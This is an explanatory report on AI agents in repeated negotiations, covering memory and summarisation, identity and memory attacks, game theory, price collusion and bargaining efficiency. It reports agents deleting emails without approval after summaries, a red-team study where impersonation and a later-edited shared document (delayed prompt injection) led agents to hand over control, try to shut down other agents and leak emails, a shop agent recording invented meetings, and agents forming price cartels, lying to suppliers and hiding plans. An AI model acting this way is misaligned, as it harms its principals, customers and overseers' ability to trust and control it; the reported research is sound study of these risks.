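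| What the model received | LongMemEval-S | BEAM | Tokens per question (LongMemEval-S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, up to 100,000 tokens | 22.2 | 24.4 | 95,700 |
| Ten original messages found by search | 78.0 | 56.0 | 1,800 |
| Best of the six constructed memories | 64.0 | 53.9 | 700 |

Searching the original messages did best on both tests and needed no preparation by a language model. The systems that build a memory took between 6 minutes and 3.6 hours per conversation to do so on LongMemEval-S. To find out where these systems failed, the researchers also gave the model exactly the stored entries that contained the answer. Four of the six systems still did much worse than the original messages, so they had evidently lost information while building the memory. The other two had kept most of the information, but their searches often missed it.

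The constructed memories did better on questions whose answer was not in the conversation. On BEAM, the best one scored 76 on these questions, compared with 61 for searching the original messages. There were only 40 such questions, but recognizing that something was never said matters in a negotiation. If the supplier writes "you agreed in spring to pay within 30 days" and the buyer never did, the agent has to notice that no such agreement exists.

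Retrieving more text gives diminishing returns. When Kim and Koch cut the number of retrieved passages from ten to three on 1,100 BEAM questions, they used 68% fewer tokens, and the average score fell from 48.9 to 43.4. Going from ten to twenty added only 2.4 points. These scores are rough, since the model that graded the answers was given neither the question nor the conversation. In one case it gave zero to "No information available" when that was the right answer. Zhou and colleagues fixed this by including the question in their grader's input.

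Stronger models probably handle a full transcript better than Qwen3-30B does, but they still have difficulty. According to *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026), even models with million-token windows struggle on BEAM as conversations lengthen, and current memory systems were weak at selective forgetting in other tests. An agent needs selective forgetting whenever the parties replace an old term with a new one. In all of these tests, the systems answer questions about long histories but do not bargain.

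### Summaries that drop the conditions

Summaries tend to keep the task and omit the restrictions on how to do it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete, but was told to wait for the user's approval before deleting any. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the software replaced it with a summary and told the agent to continue. No agent had deleted anything before the summary. Afterwards, agents deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction to wait.

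When Wang and colleagues then placed similar instructions in long conversations of several kinds, only 17% survived summarising on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found the same tendency in real programming sessions, where summaries dropped instructions about how to work six times more often than descriptions of what to build. A summary of the buyer's mandate might therefore keep "renew the parts contract" and lose "refer any contract longer than a year to the purchasing manager".

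Wang and colleagues propose storing such instructions separately. Their extractor copies them from the conversation and attaches them to each summary. With it, more than 90% of the instructions survived, and the models followed them in 93% to 96% of test questions. But agents sometimes disobey an instruction even when it is in view. In the inbox experiment, they still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the user repeated the instruction right after the summary. Summarising shorter stretches also helps. Retention reached about 90% in one setting when the input was only 10,000 tokens long, so a scaffold should summarise each of the supplier's sessions as it ends instead of waiting until there are forty. These experiments tested a user's instructions within one long session, not a counterpart's promises, but "if volume passes 500" is the same kind of easily dropped condition.

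### Do agents bargain better when they remember?

Few experiments compare agents that negotiate repeatedly with and without memory. The largest took place on 1688, Alibaba's wholesale platform, where agents contacted real merchants over several sales sessions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SPAR*, gave their agent a separate file on each merchant. After every session, it noted what had happened, why, and what to try next. The agent also kept a playbook of up to 50 tactics that it used with all merchants. It calculated its confidence in each tactic as

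(1 + successes) / (2 + uses),

so a tactic that worked in 8 of 10 cases scored 0.75. The count left out results that the model attributed to something else, such as a cut in the merchant's budget. One of the tactics that proved itself was to mention earlier conversations to returning merchants.

Each version of the agent dealt with more than 30,000 merchants. The full system raised the share of merchants who completed a target transaction by a relative 15.8% compared with an agent that had neither memory nor playbook (the paper doesn't give the underlying rates). Without the merchant files, the increase was 10.1%. The full system also needed 9.2% fewer sessions. These results are for the seller, and the conversations were more sales talks than bargaining over terms. The study did not measure whether merchants got good deals.

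Simulations give mixed evidence on whether memory helps. In *TradeWar*, an agent that carried lessons through 20 successive episodes ended with a score of 73.2, compared with 65.2 for a version that did not. The results of E-Commerce Bench are less encouraging. Fan and colleagues had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, five times each, buying repeatedly from the same suppliers. Each model could keep 20 notes that remained available after old text was deleted. A supplier's lowest acceptable price for an item never changed, so a buyer who remembered the best price it had won could insist on it next time.

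Most models failed to hold on to good prices when they reordered from the same supplier. The researchers measured how far each repeat order's price was above the best price the model had already won from that supplier, then compared the result with what the same prices would have produced in random order. Across 8,647 repeat orders, 16 of the 18 models did worse than random order, which means their prices tended to rise over time. The clearest exception was Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, whose developer, Alibaba's Qwen team, also led the study. Only 2.1% of the models' actions involved their notes. The models also kept buying from fraudulent suppliers. Of 1,141 such deals, 943 were for an item that the model bought from the same supplier at least twice. Every model had the notes, so the study can't show how much the notes helped.

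In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated 20 projects in succession. Each deal needed four votes, and one agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. The agents kept no transcripts from one negotiation to the next, only a score between 0 and 1 for how far they trusted each of the others. By the fifth negotiation, they gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82% of assessments.

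The scores did not significantly help the agents until the researchers also told them how to use the scores when proposing and voting. In one version of the game, agents run by Grok 4.1 Fast reached a deal 45.5% of the time without scores, between 35.5% and 45% with scores alone, and up to 68.5% with scores and instructions. Random scores with the same instructions gave 55.5%, so accurate scores accounted for part of the gain. Agents run by Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur more accurately but gained less. A buyer's agent with a perfect record of the supplier's habits may likewise need instructions in its mandate for using that record, such as "never reopen above the last agreed price without a reason".

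### Impersonation, planted entries and leaks

Everything so far assumes that the agent knows who is writing and that nobody tampers with its notes. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people try to break these assumptions. They gave six agents their own email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and memory files that the agents could edit. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. Nobody was negotiating a contract, and the researchers looked for examples of failure without measuring how often each occurs. They also gave the agents broad permissions and let several people talk to them, against the security advice for the software.

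One researcher changed his display name to Chris, the name of an agent's owner. In their existing channel, the agent noticed that his account number had not changed and refused his requests. He then opened a new private channel, where the agent could not see the earlier conversation. The agent accepted him as Chris, deleted its memory files and gave him administrative control. Someone posing as the supplier's new account manager could try the same thing to change the bank details for payments.

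The proposed remedy is to put the owner's permanent account number in the agent's standing instructions. The agent's success in the original channel suggests that this check works when the agent has the number, but the study did not test it in a new channel, and a number from one platform does not work on another. Shapira and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity, such as cryptographic signatures, the more general solution. In another case, two agents received an email claiming someone had taken over their owner's Discord account. They rejected the claim after asking that same account for confirmation, but a real thief could have given the same reply. An agent should confirm a change of contact through a different channel that it already knows.

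False entries can reach an agent's memory through a document that someone else controls. A researcher persuaded an agent to write a "constitution" for the Discord server with him and to save a link to it in its memory. He later edited the document to add instructions, a delayed form of prompt injection. The agent refused about half the time, but he reworded the instructions until it complied in every case. It tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server and, without being asked, shared the document with another agent. A supplier that hosts a shared list of agreed terms could similarly change it after the buyer's agent saves a link. The buyer's agent could instead store a dated copy and let only its principal approve changes, but the study tested neither safeguard.

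A counterpart may also try to have true entries removed. After an agent named a researcher in a public post, the researcher pressed it with repeated complaints until it deleted all the researchers' names and email addresses from its memory. It refused to delete the whole file. False entries can also appear without an attacker. In 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office. The agent kept notes because the full history would not fit in its context window. It described a conversation with a supplier's employee who did not exist and said it had signed a contract in person at the address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. Its notes later contained a meeting that had never happened. Anthropic suggested a system for tracking dealings with customers. If each entry in such a system had to cite an actual message, an invented meeting would be easier to catch.

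An agent that serves several clients can also pass information between them. When a researcher claimed to be in a hurry, one of the agents in the two-week study sent him a list of 124 emails, most unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to disclose a social security number that appeared in an email, but forwarded the whole email, number included, when asked for it. A rule against revealing a client's reservation price could fail in the same way if the agent sends a rival the whole file containing the price.

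The obvious remedy is to give each client a separate memory and load only that client's file, because a model can't repeat text it has never received. The study did not test this. Shared lessons also need checking, because a playbook like SPAR's is designed to carry experience from one merchant to the next. General advice such as "offer a trial when the merchant hesitates" is harmless, but an entry such as "this merchant settles at 92" reveals a specific merchant's terms.

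### When the company replaces the model

Companies often replace their models, and their suppliers may notice. E-Commerce Bench scores a buyer 0 if it pays the public reference price and 1 if it pays the supplier's lowest acceptable price. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.65, Opus 4.7 averaged 0.81 and Opus 4.8 averaged 0.66. Each model chose its own products and suppliers, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a supplier whose customer upgraded twice might face a much tougher negotiator and then a softer one, even though the customer's mandate stayed the same.

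Storing the mandate and the record of commitments outside the model, as *TradeWar* does with its strategy notes, lets a new model start with the same facts. The new model may still interpret "be firm on price" differently from the old one. None of these experiments replaces the model partway through a relationship. Before switching, a company could run the new model on past sessions and compare its offers with the old model's.

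Even a single model may not keep to a policy it has announced. When an employee pointed out to Anthropic's shopkeeping agent that nearly all its customers qualified for discount codes, the agent announced that it would stop offering them. Within days it was offering them again.

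## Does the prospect of meeting again make AI agents cooperate or collude?

Economists use the same calculation to explain how repeated dealings can sustain both honest partnerships and cartels. An agent that remembers how a supplier behaved last year can reward or punish it this year. If both sides expect this, each has a reason to keep its word even where no court would enforce it. The same expectation can also stop three competing suppliers from undercutting one another, so the buyer pays more.

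### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose that every month the supplier can use good steel or a cheaper grade, and the buyer can pay on time or late. Neither learns what the other did until the month ends. If both keep their promises (they "cooperate"), each earns 3 points. If both break them (they "defect"), each earns 1. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single month, defecting earns more whatever the other side does, so two self-interested parties both defect and get 1 point each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. By convention, T is the temptation to defect alone (5), R is the reward for cooperating together (3) and P is the punishment when both defect (1).

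Now let the months continue with no fixed end. Each side cooperates until the other defects, and from then on it always defects. With a discount factor of δ, a party that keeps cooperating earns R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A party that defects earns T once and P in every later month. Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

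δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the discount factor has to be at least 2/4, or 0.5, for cooperating to be worth as much as defecting. At exactly 0.5, both options are worth 6 points. At 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14.

The discount factor also has to include the chance that the parties never meet again. If a gain keeps 0.9 of its value from one month to the next, but there is only an even chance of another month, the effective factor is 0.45, which is too low to make cooperation worthwhile. Cooperation is even harder to sustain when both sides know which month is the last. Neither side can later punish a defection in that month, so both should defect. Their choices in the month before can't change that, so they should defect then too, and so on back to the first month.

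A high discount factor makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two parties that always defect also have no reason to change, since neither gains by cooperating alone. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory identifies which outcomes parties can sustain but doesn't predict which one they will reach. Only experiments can show which outcome language models reach.

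### The same calculation for a cartel

Suppose three suppliers sell identical parts and every buyer takes the cheapest. If the suppliers compete, they push the price down to cost and make no profit. If they all hold a higher price, they make a combined profit of 24 a month, or 8 each. A supplier that slightly undercuts the others takes almost all 24 for one month, but then the others cut their prices to cost and nobody makes a profit.

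For n sellers with a joint profit of Π, holding the price is worth (Π/n)/(1 − δ) and undercutting is worth about Π. Holding is at least as good if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

This is the same condition as in the prisoner's dilemma, with T = Π, R = Π/n and P = 0. Two sellers need a discount factor of at least one half, and three need at least two thirds. Eight sellers need at least seven eighths, because each earns only 3 by holding the price and could still take 24 by undercutting.

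The minimum discount factor of seven eighths applies to a single round, and software can reprice every day. A seller that values next year's money at 0.9 of this year's has a daily discount factor of about 0.9997, well above that minimum. Impatience is therefore unlikely to stop agents from holding a joint price. They still have to settle on a price and notice when someone undercuts it.

Partners who cooperate share the gain, but a cartel's gain comes from its customers. In the supply contract, the buyer's reservation price of 100 came from a rival firm's quote. If the two suppliers had coordinated, and the rival would otherwise have quoted 90, the buyer's agent would accept prices between 90 and 100 that it should refuse. Better bargaining would not correct this, because the agent's outside option is based on an inflated quote.

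### Reputation and informal contracts

Courts can't enforce much of what a supplier promises. A promise of "priority treatment" in a shortage is too vague for a judge, but the supplier may still honour it to keep the customer. Economists call this a relational contract, and the same reasoning shows when the buyer can rely on one. At a price of 90, the supplier gains 10 a year. If it breaks its promise and the buyer leaves, it loses that 10 a year, starting next year. With an annual discount factor of 0.8, this loss is worth 0.8 × 10/0.2, or 40 today. The buyer can rely on the promise as long as breaking it would save the supplier less than 40.

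If the buyer's agent bargains the price down to 82, the supplier gains only 2 a year and has only 8 to lose. An agent that claims nearly all the surplus therefore gives the other side less reason to keep its informal promises.

To enforce such a promise, the buyer's agent needs a record of past promises and a way to recognise the supplier, both covered in the previous section. The record should also include why a promise failed, because a supplier that had no steel for any customer has not broken its word in the same way as one that favoured another customer.

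Reputation extends the same pressure to parties that may never meet twice. A supplier has something to lose even in a one-off deal if other buyers will hear about a broken promise. This requires truthful reports, a place to share them and names that parties can't abandon without a loss. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) argues that agents lack most of this today and enter the market "with no reputation to lose". The company behind an agent usually has a reputation, but its past conduct may be a poor guide if it has recently changed the model that the agent runs on.

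### How language models play repeated games

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test in which GPT-4 played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a simple program. The program defected in the first round and cooperated in the rest. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that one defection. When the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in the third round. When they told it exactly what the program would do, it defected in every round, which earns the most against a player that never retaliates.

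GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models differ widely. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Most games lasted ten rounds with the same player, and the models knew this from the start. Three of them show how different the results were in games about cooperation:

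| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated overall | 71.5% | 56.2% | 1.5% |
| Cooperated in the last round | 56.9% | 0% | Below 2.7% |
| Cooperated after the other player had cooperated | 92.8% | 77.5% | 2.1% |
| Cooperated after the other player had defected | 4.5% | 2.8% | 1.0% |

Studies that Affonso cites found that people cooperate about 37% of the time in single encounters and 10% to 20% in the last round of a repeated game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine, then never in round ten. This fits a 1980s theory of reputation, in which even a selfish player cooperates for a while so that others will keep cooperating with it, then exploits their cooperation at the end. A buyer whose supplier uses such a model has reason to be careful about announcing that this year's contract will be the last.

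Claude's habit of cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection is close to tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. It allows a relationship to recover as soon as the other side cooperates again. But when both players use it, an accident can start a cycle of retaliation. If a truck breaks down and the buyer pays late in response, the supplier retaliates for the late payment, and the cycle continues. In 1992 the biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund worked out how often a player should forgive when such errors happen. With these payoffs, a player should forgive about one defection in three, far more than any model in the table forgave. Akata and colleagues' result suggests an easy remedy, which is to state in the mandate that deliveries sometimes go wrong by accident.

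In Affonso's bargaining games, models demanded between 32% and 51% of the total, and cooperative models did not demand less than others. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% between versions of Google's Flash models. Replacing an agent's model can therefore change how reliable the agent is as a partner, as well as how hard it bargains. The games had no conversation and used neutral letters for the options. Affonso also ran only one trial per pairing for the newest models, so small differences between them mean little.

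Agents may still fail to cooperate when they can talk to each other. Anthropic had communicating agents play a repeated dilemma, and they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score. Anthropic gives no figures but sees the result as a case of agents being too similar. An agent that plans to defect just before the others gains nothing if the others run on the same model and reach the same plan. The risk is greatest where one model is popular on both sides of a market.

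In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to each convert the same program into a different programming language. The agents did not know about each other at first, and only one could succeed. Over four hours, they could agree on a truce, give up or force the others out. Anthropic ran this 120 times per model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. But the more capable agents weren't always peaceful, and some runs with the Mythos models reached a truce only after one agent had won by force.

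Several groups of Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide which version of the program ran best. The losers accepted the result, although this meant abandoning their own users' instructions. In one group, an agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language. A truce can therefore end a conflict between agents but leave an agent's user worse off. The agents had no reason to expect another encounter, so these results show how they handle a conflict but not how the prospect of meeting again affects them.

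### Joint prices, with and without a private channel

In Anthropic's pricing experiment, between three and eight agents competed in a market where each bought at the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began coordinating almost at once and had agreed on price floors by the third round. One wrote in its first message that a price war would only destroy everyone's margins. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

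By the condition above, eight sellers need more patience than three to collude, but Anthropic does not report how much prices rose in groups of different sizes. The experiment shows that closing the private channel is not enough to prevent collusion. Customers use a public list of prices to decide where to buy, but sellers can also use it to check whether a rival has undercut them.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) studied silent coordination in more detail. Two agents run by GPT-4 sold competing products for 300 rounds. Each agent saw its own sales and profits and both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, and could leave itself notes for the next decision. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation, retaliation or price wars. The agents could not exchange messages and were not told that the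 other seller was a machine.

Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each, and prices settled above the competitive level under both. One version repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, and its agents together earned almost as much as a monopolist would have. The other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, and its agents set lower prices than those given the first version. A manager could easily write either sentence without thinking about competitors.

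To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in a run, replaced the agent's notes with notes about avoiding a price war, and let the run continue, which can't be done with human subjects. The agent then set substantially higher prices than before. The prices also followed the logic of the cartel calculation, though with milder penalties. After a rival cut its price, an agent kept its own price lower for several rounds, though the reduction shrank each round. The main results held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

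### A year of vending machines

These pricing games reduce each round to one number. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a richer simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model manages a vending machine business for one simulated year and tries to end with as much money as possible. It bargains by email with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other. Few other experiments give an agent continuing relationships with suppliers and rivals at once.

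In a July 2026 run, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all bought drinks at $1.50. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. According to TechCrunch's account, which Reece (2026) quotes, the other two agreed and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the run, adds that Opus's water sales dropped to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation and later matched its price. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty for Opus. Management acknowledged every complaint but never intervened.

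A cartel needs harsh punishment to keep its members from undercutting one another. At $2.15, each seller earned 65 cents a bottle on roughly a third of the sales. If Sol alone charged $2.14 for a day and made nearly all the sales, it would earn almost three times its usual daily profit. If its rivals then cut their prices to cost, two days without profit would cancel the gain. But if they only matched $2.14 and everyone stayed there, Sol would lose a cent a bottle on its third of the market, and it would take about 127 days to cancel the gain. Opus's answer was closer to the mild punishment, so Sol risked little by undercutting, and customers saved one cent a bottle.

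Sol started this breach, but over the whole test it broke only two agreements and Kimi one, while Opus 5 broke 11, as Vending Times (2026) reports. Nor is the willingness to collude a fixed trait of a company's models:

- In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that its "pricing coordination worked", according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026).
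- Anthropic traced the cartels to training on business tasks and training to withstand hostile agents, as Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recounts. It left this training out for Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared from the Arena.
- Claude Fable 5 brought it back. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes it as the only model to start a cartel in an Arena game against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Opus 4.8 still did so in 4 of 12, so the change in training had not removed the tendency everywhere.
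- Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, as Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports.

A model could refuse to collude and still make money. GPT-6 Sol didn't take part in any cartel in its four Arena games, and it won three of them. When it ran a machine alone, it earned more on average than Opus 5 did ($14,428 against $11,182).

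However, agents that refused to join cartels were not necessarily honest with suppliers. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers, even though a year is long enough for a relationship to matter. Many of the lies were about another supplier's prices, which the recipient could not check, and the prospect of future business deters only breaches that the other side can discover.

### Do simulated markets exaggerate collusion?

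There are good reasons to suspect that the test conditions encourage collusion more than a real market would. *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's tests for Anthropic, quotes Arena instructions that threaten to shut down agents that earn too little. The models had also identified the setting as a simulation, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, and nobody enforced any law. In a real market, a supplier's agent would usually face more competitors, which would run on different software, have different information and belong to owners who worry about fines.

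Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several of these differences in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Their agents, which ran on versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1, set prices repeatedly without sending messages. The researchers made an agent "patient" or "short-sighted" by setting the time horizon in its instructions. The table shows how far prices ended above the competitive level.

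| Sellers in the market | Price increase |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data about its rival | 7% |
| A patient agent and a conventional learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

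Most of these results fit the theory. A short-sighted seller gains more from undercutting than it expects to lose later. A seller that can't see its rival's prices can't tell whether it lost customers to a secret price cut or just had a bad month, so it can't punish reliably. Five sellers never reached lasting coordination. But three raised prices more than two did, although they took longer. Pairing a large, strong model with a small, weak one did not help customers either, because the large model set a high price and the small one followed.

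Whether pricing agents keep prices high can depend as much on the details of their software as on the number of sellers. Bichler and colleagues studied a market in which all products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw their rivals' past prices and chose a new price every round kept prices high. Other agents received only summaries of past results and, every 25 rounds, chose how often to charge each possible price. When two of these agents competed, prices fell towards the competitive level. In some mixed markets, one agent set a high price and the other kept undercutting it, but both stayed above cost. Most pairs of conventional learning programs eventually drove prices down to near cost in the same market, though some needed millions of rounds.

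The objection is partly right. Two identical agents that see everything are close to the best conditions for collusion, and a 22% price increase between them doesn't predict what would happen in a market with five different sellers. But differences between sellers don't reliably prevent collusion. Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high when the two firms used different pricing agents, while Keppo and colleagues found that a conventional program disrupted coordination. Anthropic's agents matched prices in groups of up to eight, but without published price increases, they are hard to compare with Keppo and colleagues' groups of five.

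Evidence from real markets is another reason not to dismiss the simulations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises a study of German petrol stations, which found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Another study found price changes on Amazon that look like tacit collusion. The software in these studies was conventional, not based on language models, and it posted prices instead of negotiating. The studies show that software can weaken competition among real firms, but not how often negotiating agents will do so.

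### What competition law forbids

Cartel law in the United States and the European Union depends on whether firms coordinated, not on whether prices are high. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation. A firm that watches its rivals' prices and decides on its own not to undercut them breaks neither rule. The US Supreme Court said in 1993 that such tacit coordination is not unlawful in itself.

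Using software to fix prices makes little legal difference when people have made the agreement. In 2015, a seller of posters on Amazon pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with competitors under a deal they carried out with pricing programs. Firms can also face legal action over their use of a shared service. In 2016, the EU's highest court considered a booking system that had told travel agencies it would cap their discounts. It ruled that courts could presume an agency had taken part in collusion if it knew of the message and did not object. Keppo and colleagues describe how the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted the sharing of information among competitors.

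Under these rules, the price floors that Anthropic's agents agreed on in a private channel look like those of an ordinary cartel, and so does Sol's floor of $2.15. The agents that matched public listings to the penny may have cost customers just as much, but firms that did the same independently would probably be within the law. Researchers also disagree about whether to use the word "collusion." Fish and colleagues use it for high prices that learning programs reach without any human design, while Bichler and colleagues avoid it because of its legal meaning.

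In one simulation, Claude Fable 5 stayed just on the permitted side of this line. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes how it refused a cartel invitation in writing while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. A human manager who did this would have a good defence, since it is lawful to refuse the invitation and then follow the market price. Investigators seldom get to read why a manager left a price unchanged, but an agent's plan exists as text, which a company can store and a court might demand.

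It is less clear what happens when no person intended anything. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* argues that it may be impossible to ascribe intent to an agent in the traditional sense, and hard to tell explicit from tacit collusion when agents communicate in ways people don't follow. US enforcers have signalled that they will not accept this as an excuse, though their statements are not court rulings. In a speech quoted by Keppo and colleagues, one official warned of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". Another, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", as Fish and colleagues report.

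Regulators could also make joint prices harder to sustain. Keppo and colleagues suggest restricting the exchange of data between competitors and examining whether a merger would give firms the same pricing goals. Bichler and colleagues argue that auditors should check which rival prices a model sees and how often it acts, as well as the model and its prompt, because the same model can compete or keep prices high depending on these conditions. Companies can also instruct their own agents to avoid collusion. This may do more than a ban on messages to rivals, which would not have stopped Anthropic's agents from matching the public listings. An instruction to avoid collusion changed how GPT-5-mini set prices in Keppo and colleagues' tests.

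## How good are the deals that AI agents reach with each other, and who gets the larger share?

An agent that refuses to join a cartel can still negotiate a poor contract for its principal. The two sides may fail to capture part of the surplus, or the counterpart may take most of it. Researchers measure both failures by comparing the agents' deals with those that perfectly rational negotiators would have made.

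### What perfectly rational negotiators would do

Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, which the first section applied mainly to equally patient parties, also has a general formula for parties that differ in patience. Let d1 be the first proposer's discount factor and d2 the responder's.

Suppose the first party keeps a share x whenever it proposes, and the other keeps a share y whenever it proposes. As in the simpler case, each proposer offers exactly what refusing and proposing a round later would be worth to the other side, so 1 − x = d2·y and 1 − y = d1·x. Replacing y in the first equation with 1 − d1·x gives 1 − x = d2(1 − d1·x), and therefore

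x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2).

As in the supply contract, the first proposer gets 52.6 out of 100 if both discount factors are 0.9 (0.1/0.19), and 71.4 if the responder's is 0.8 (0.2/0.28). If the less patient party opens instead, it gets 35.7 and the patient party gets 64.3. Patience therefore matters more than opening, which adds about 7 points to the patient party's share here.

In this model, the responder accepts the first offer, so no value is lost to delay. With discount factors of 0.9, five more rounds would reduce a surplus of 100 to 59. A party with a discount factor of 0.8 that holds out for three more rounds must nearly double its share to break even (1/0.8³ is about 1.95).

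Real negotiators hold out, often because they don't know how much the other side can afford. A useful test of AI agents therefore has to include information that one side knows and the other doesn't.

### A contract with a secret

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had agents negotiate a supply contract that sets a quantity and a total payment. The seller makes parts at a cost of 30 each, and the buyer resells them at 60. Only the buyer knows whether its customers will want about 80 parts or about 40, and the seller considers both equally likely. Parts the buyer can't resell earn nothing.

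The best quantity for the two sides together is 80 parts if demand is strong and 40 if it is weak. Allowing for some uncertainty about exact sales, the expected surplus is about 2,160 when demand is strong and 960 when it is weak.

A buyer with strong demand may gain by hiding it. Suppose the seller would charge such a buyer 4,000 for 80 parts. The buyer expects about 4,560 in sales and would earn 560. If it pretends that demand is weak and gets 40 parts for 1,700, it sells them all for 2,400 and earns 700. The seller's profit drops from 1,600 to 500, and the joint gain drops from 2,160 to 1,200. The seller would have to charge no more than about 3,860 for the 80 parts for the buyer to earn at least as much by being honest.

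Liang and Xu compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side acts in its own interest given its beliefs and revises those beliefs correctly after every offer. In this equilibrium, the parties agree at once when the buyer makes the first offer. When the seller makes the first offer, a buyer with strong demand accepts it, and a buyer with weak demand refuses and makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts. Negotiations in this equilibrium last 1.25 rounds on average.

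The agents knew everything, including both discount factors and the formulas for both sides' profits, except the buyer's secret. They were instructed never to accept a loss but were not told the best strategy. They had ten rounds to agree and could send a short message with each offer. If they did not reach a deal, both sides got nothing.

The study covers 9,840 negotiations and nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main experiment's 2,160 negotiations, the same model played both sides (self-play). These agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before deducting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, and under the discount factors in their instructions, they lost between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus to this delay.

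| | Deals reached | Rounds | Surplus captured | Surplus after delay | Contracts that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Older, weaker models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Theoretical solution | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | – |

The strongest models found the best contracts but took the longest, and their advantage disappears after deducting for delay. Results vary more between individual models than between the groups. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 kept 76.9% of the surplus after delay. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max captured slightly more than GPT-5.2 before that deduction (98.7% against 98.2%), but it needed 3.75 rounds and kept 50.8%, less than any of the older models.

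How much this matters depends on how long each round takes. Agents exchange offers in seconds, so taking three rounds instead of one may make no difference to a company. If a purchasing manager has to approve every offer overnight, each extra round adds about a day. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test, not as an estimate of what companies lose.

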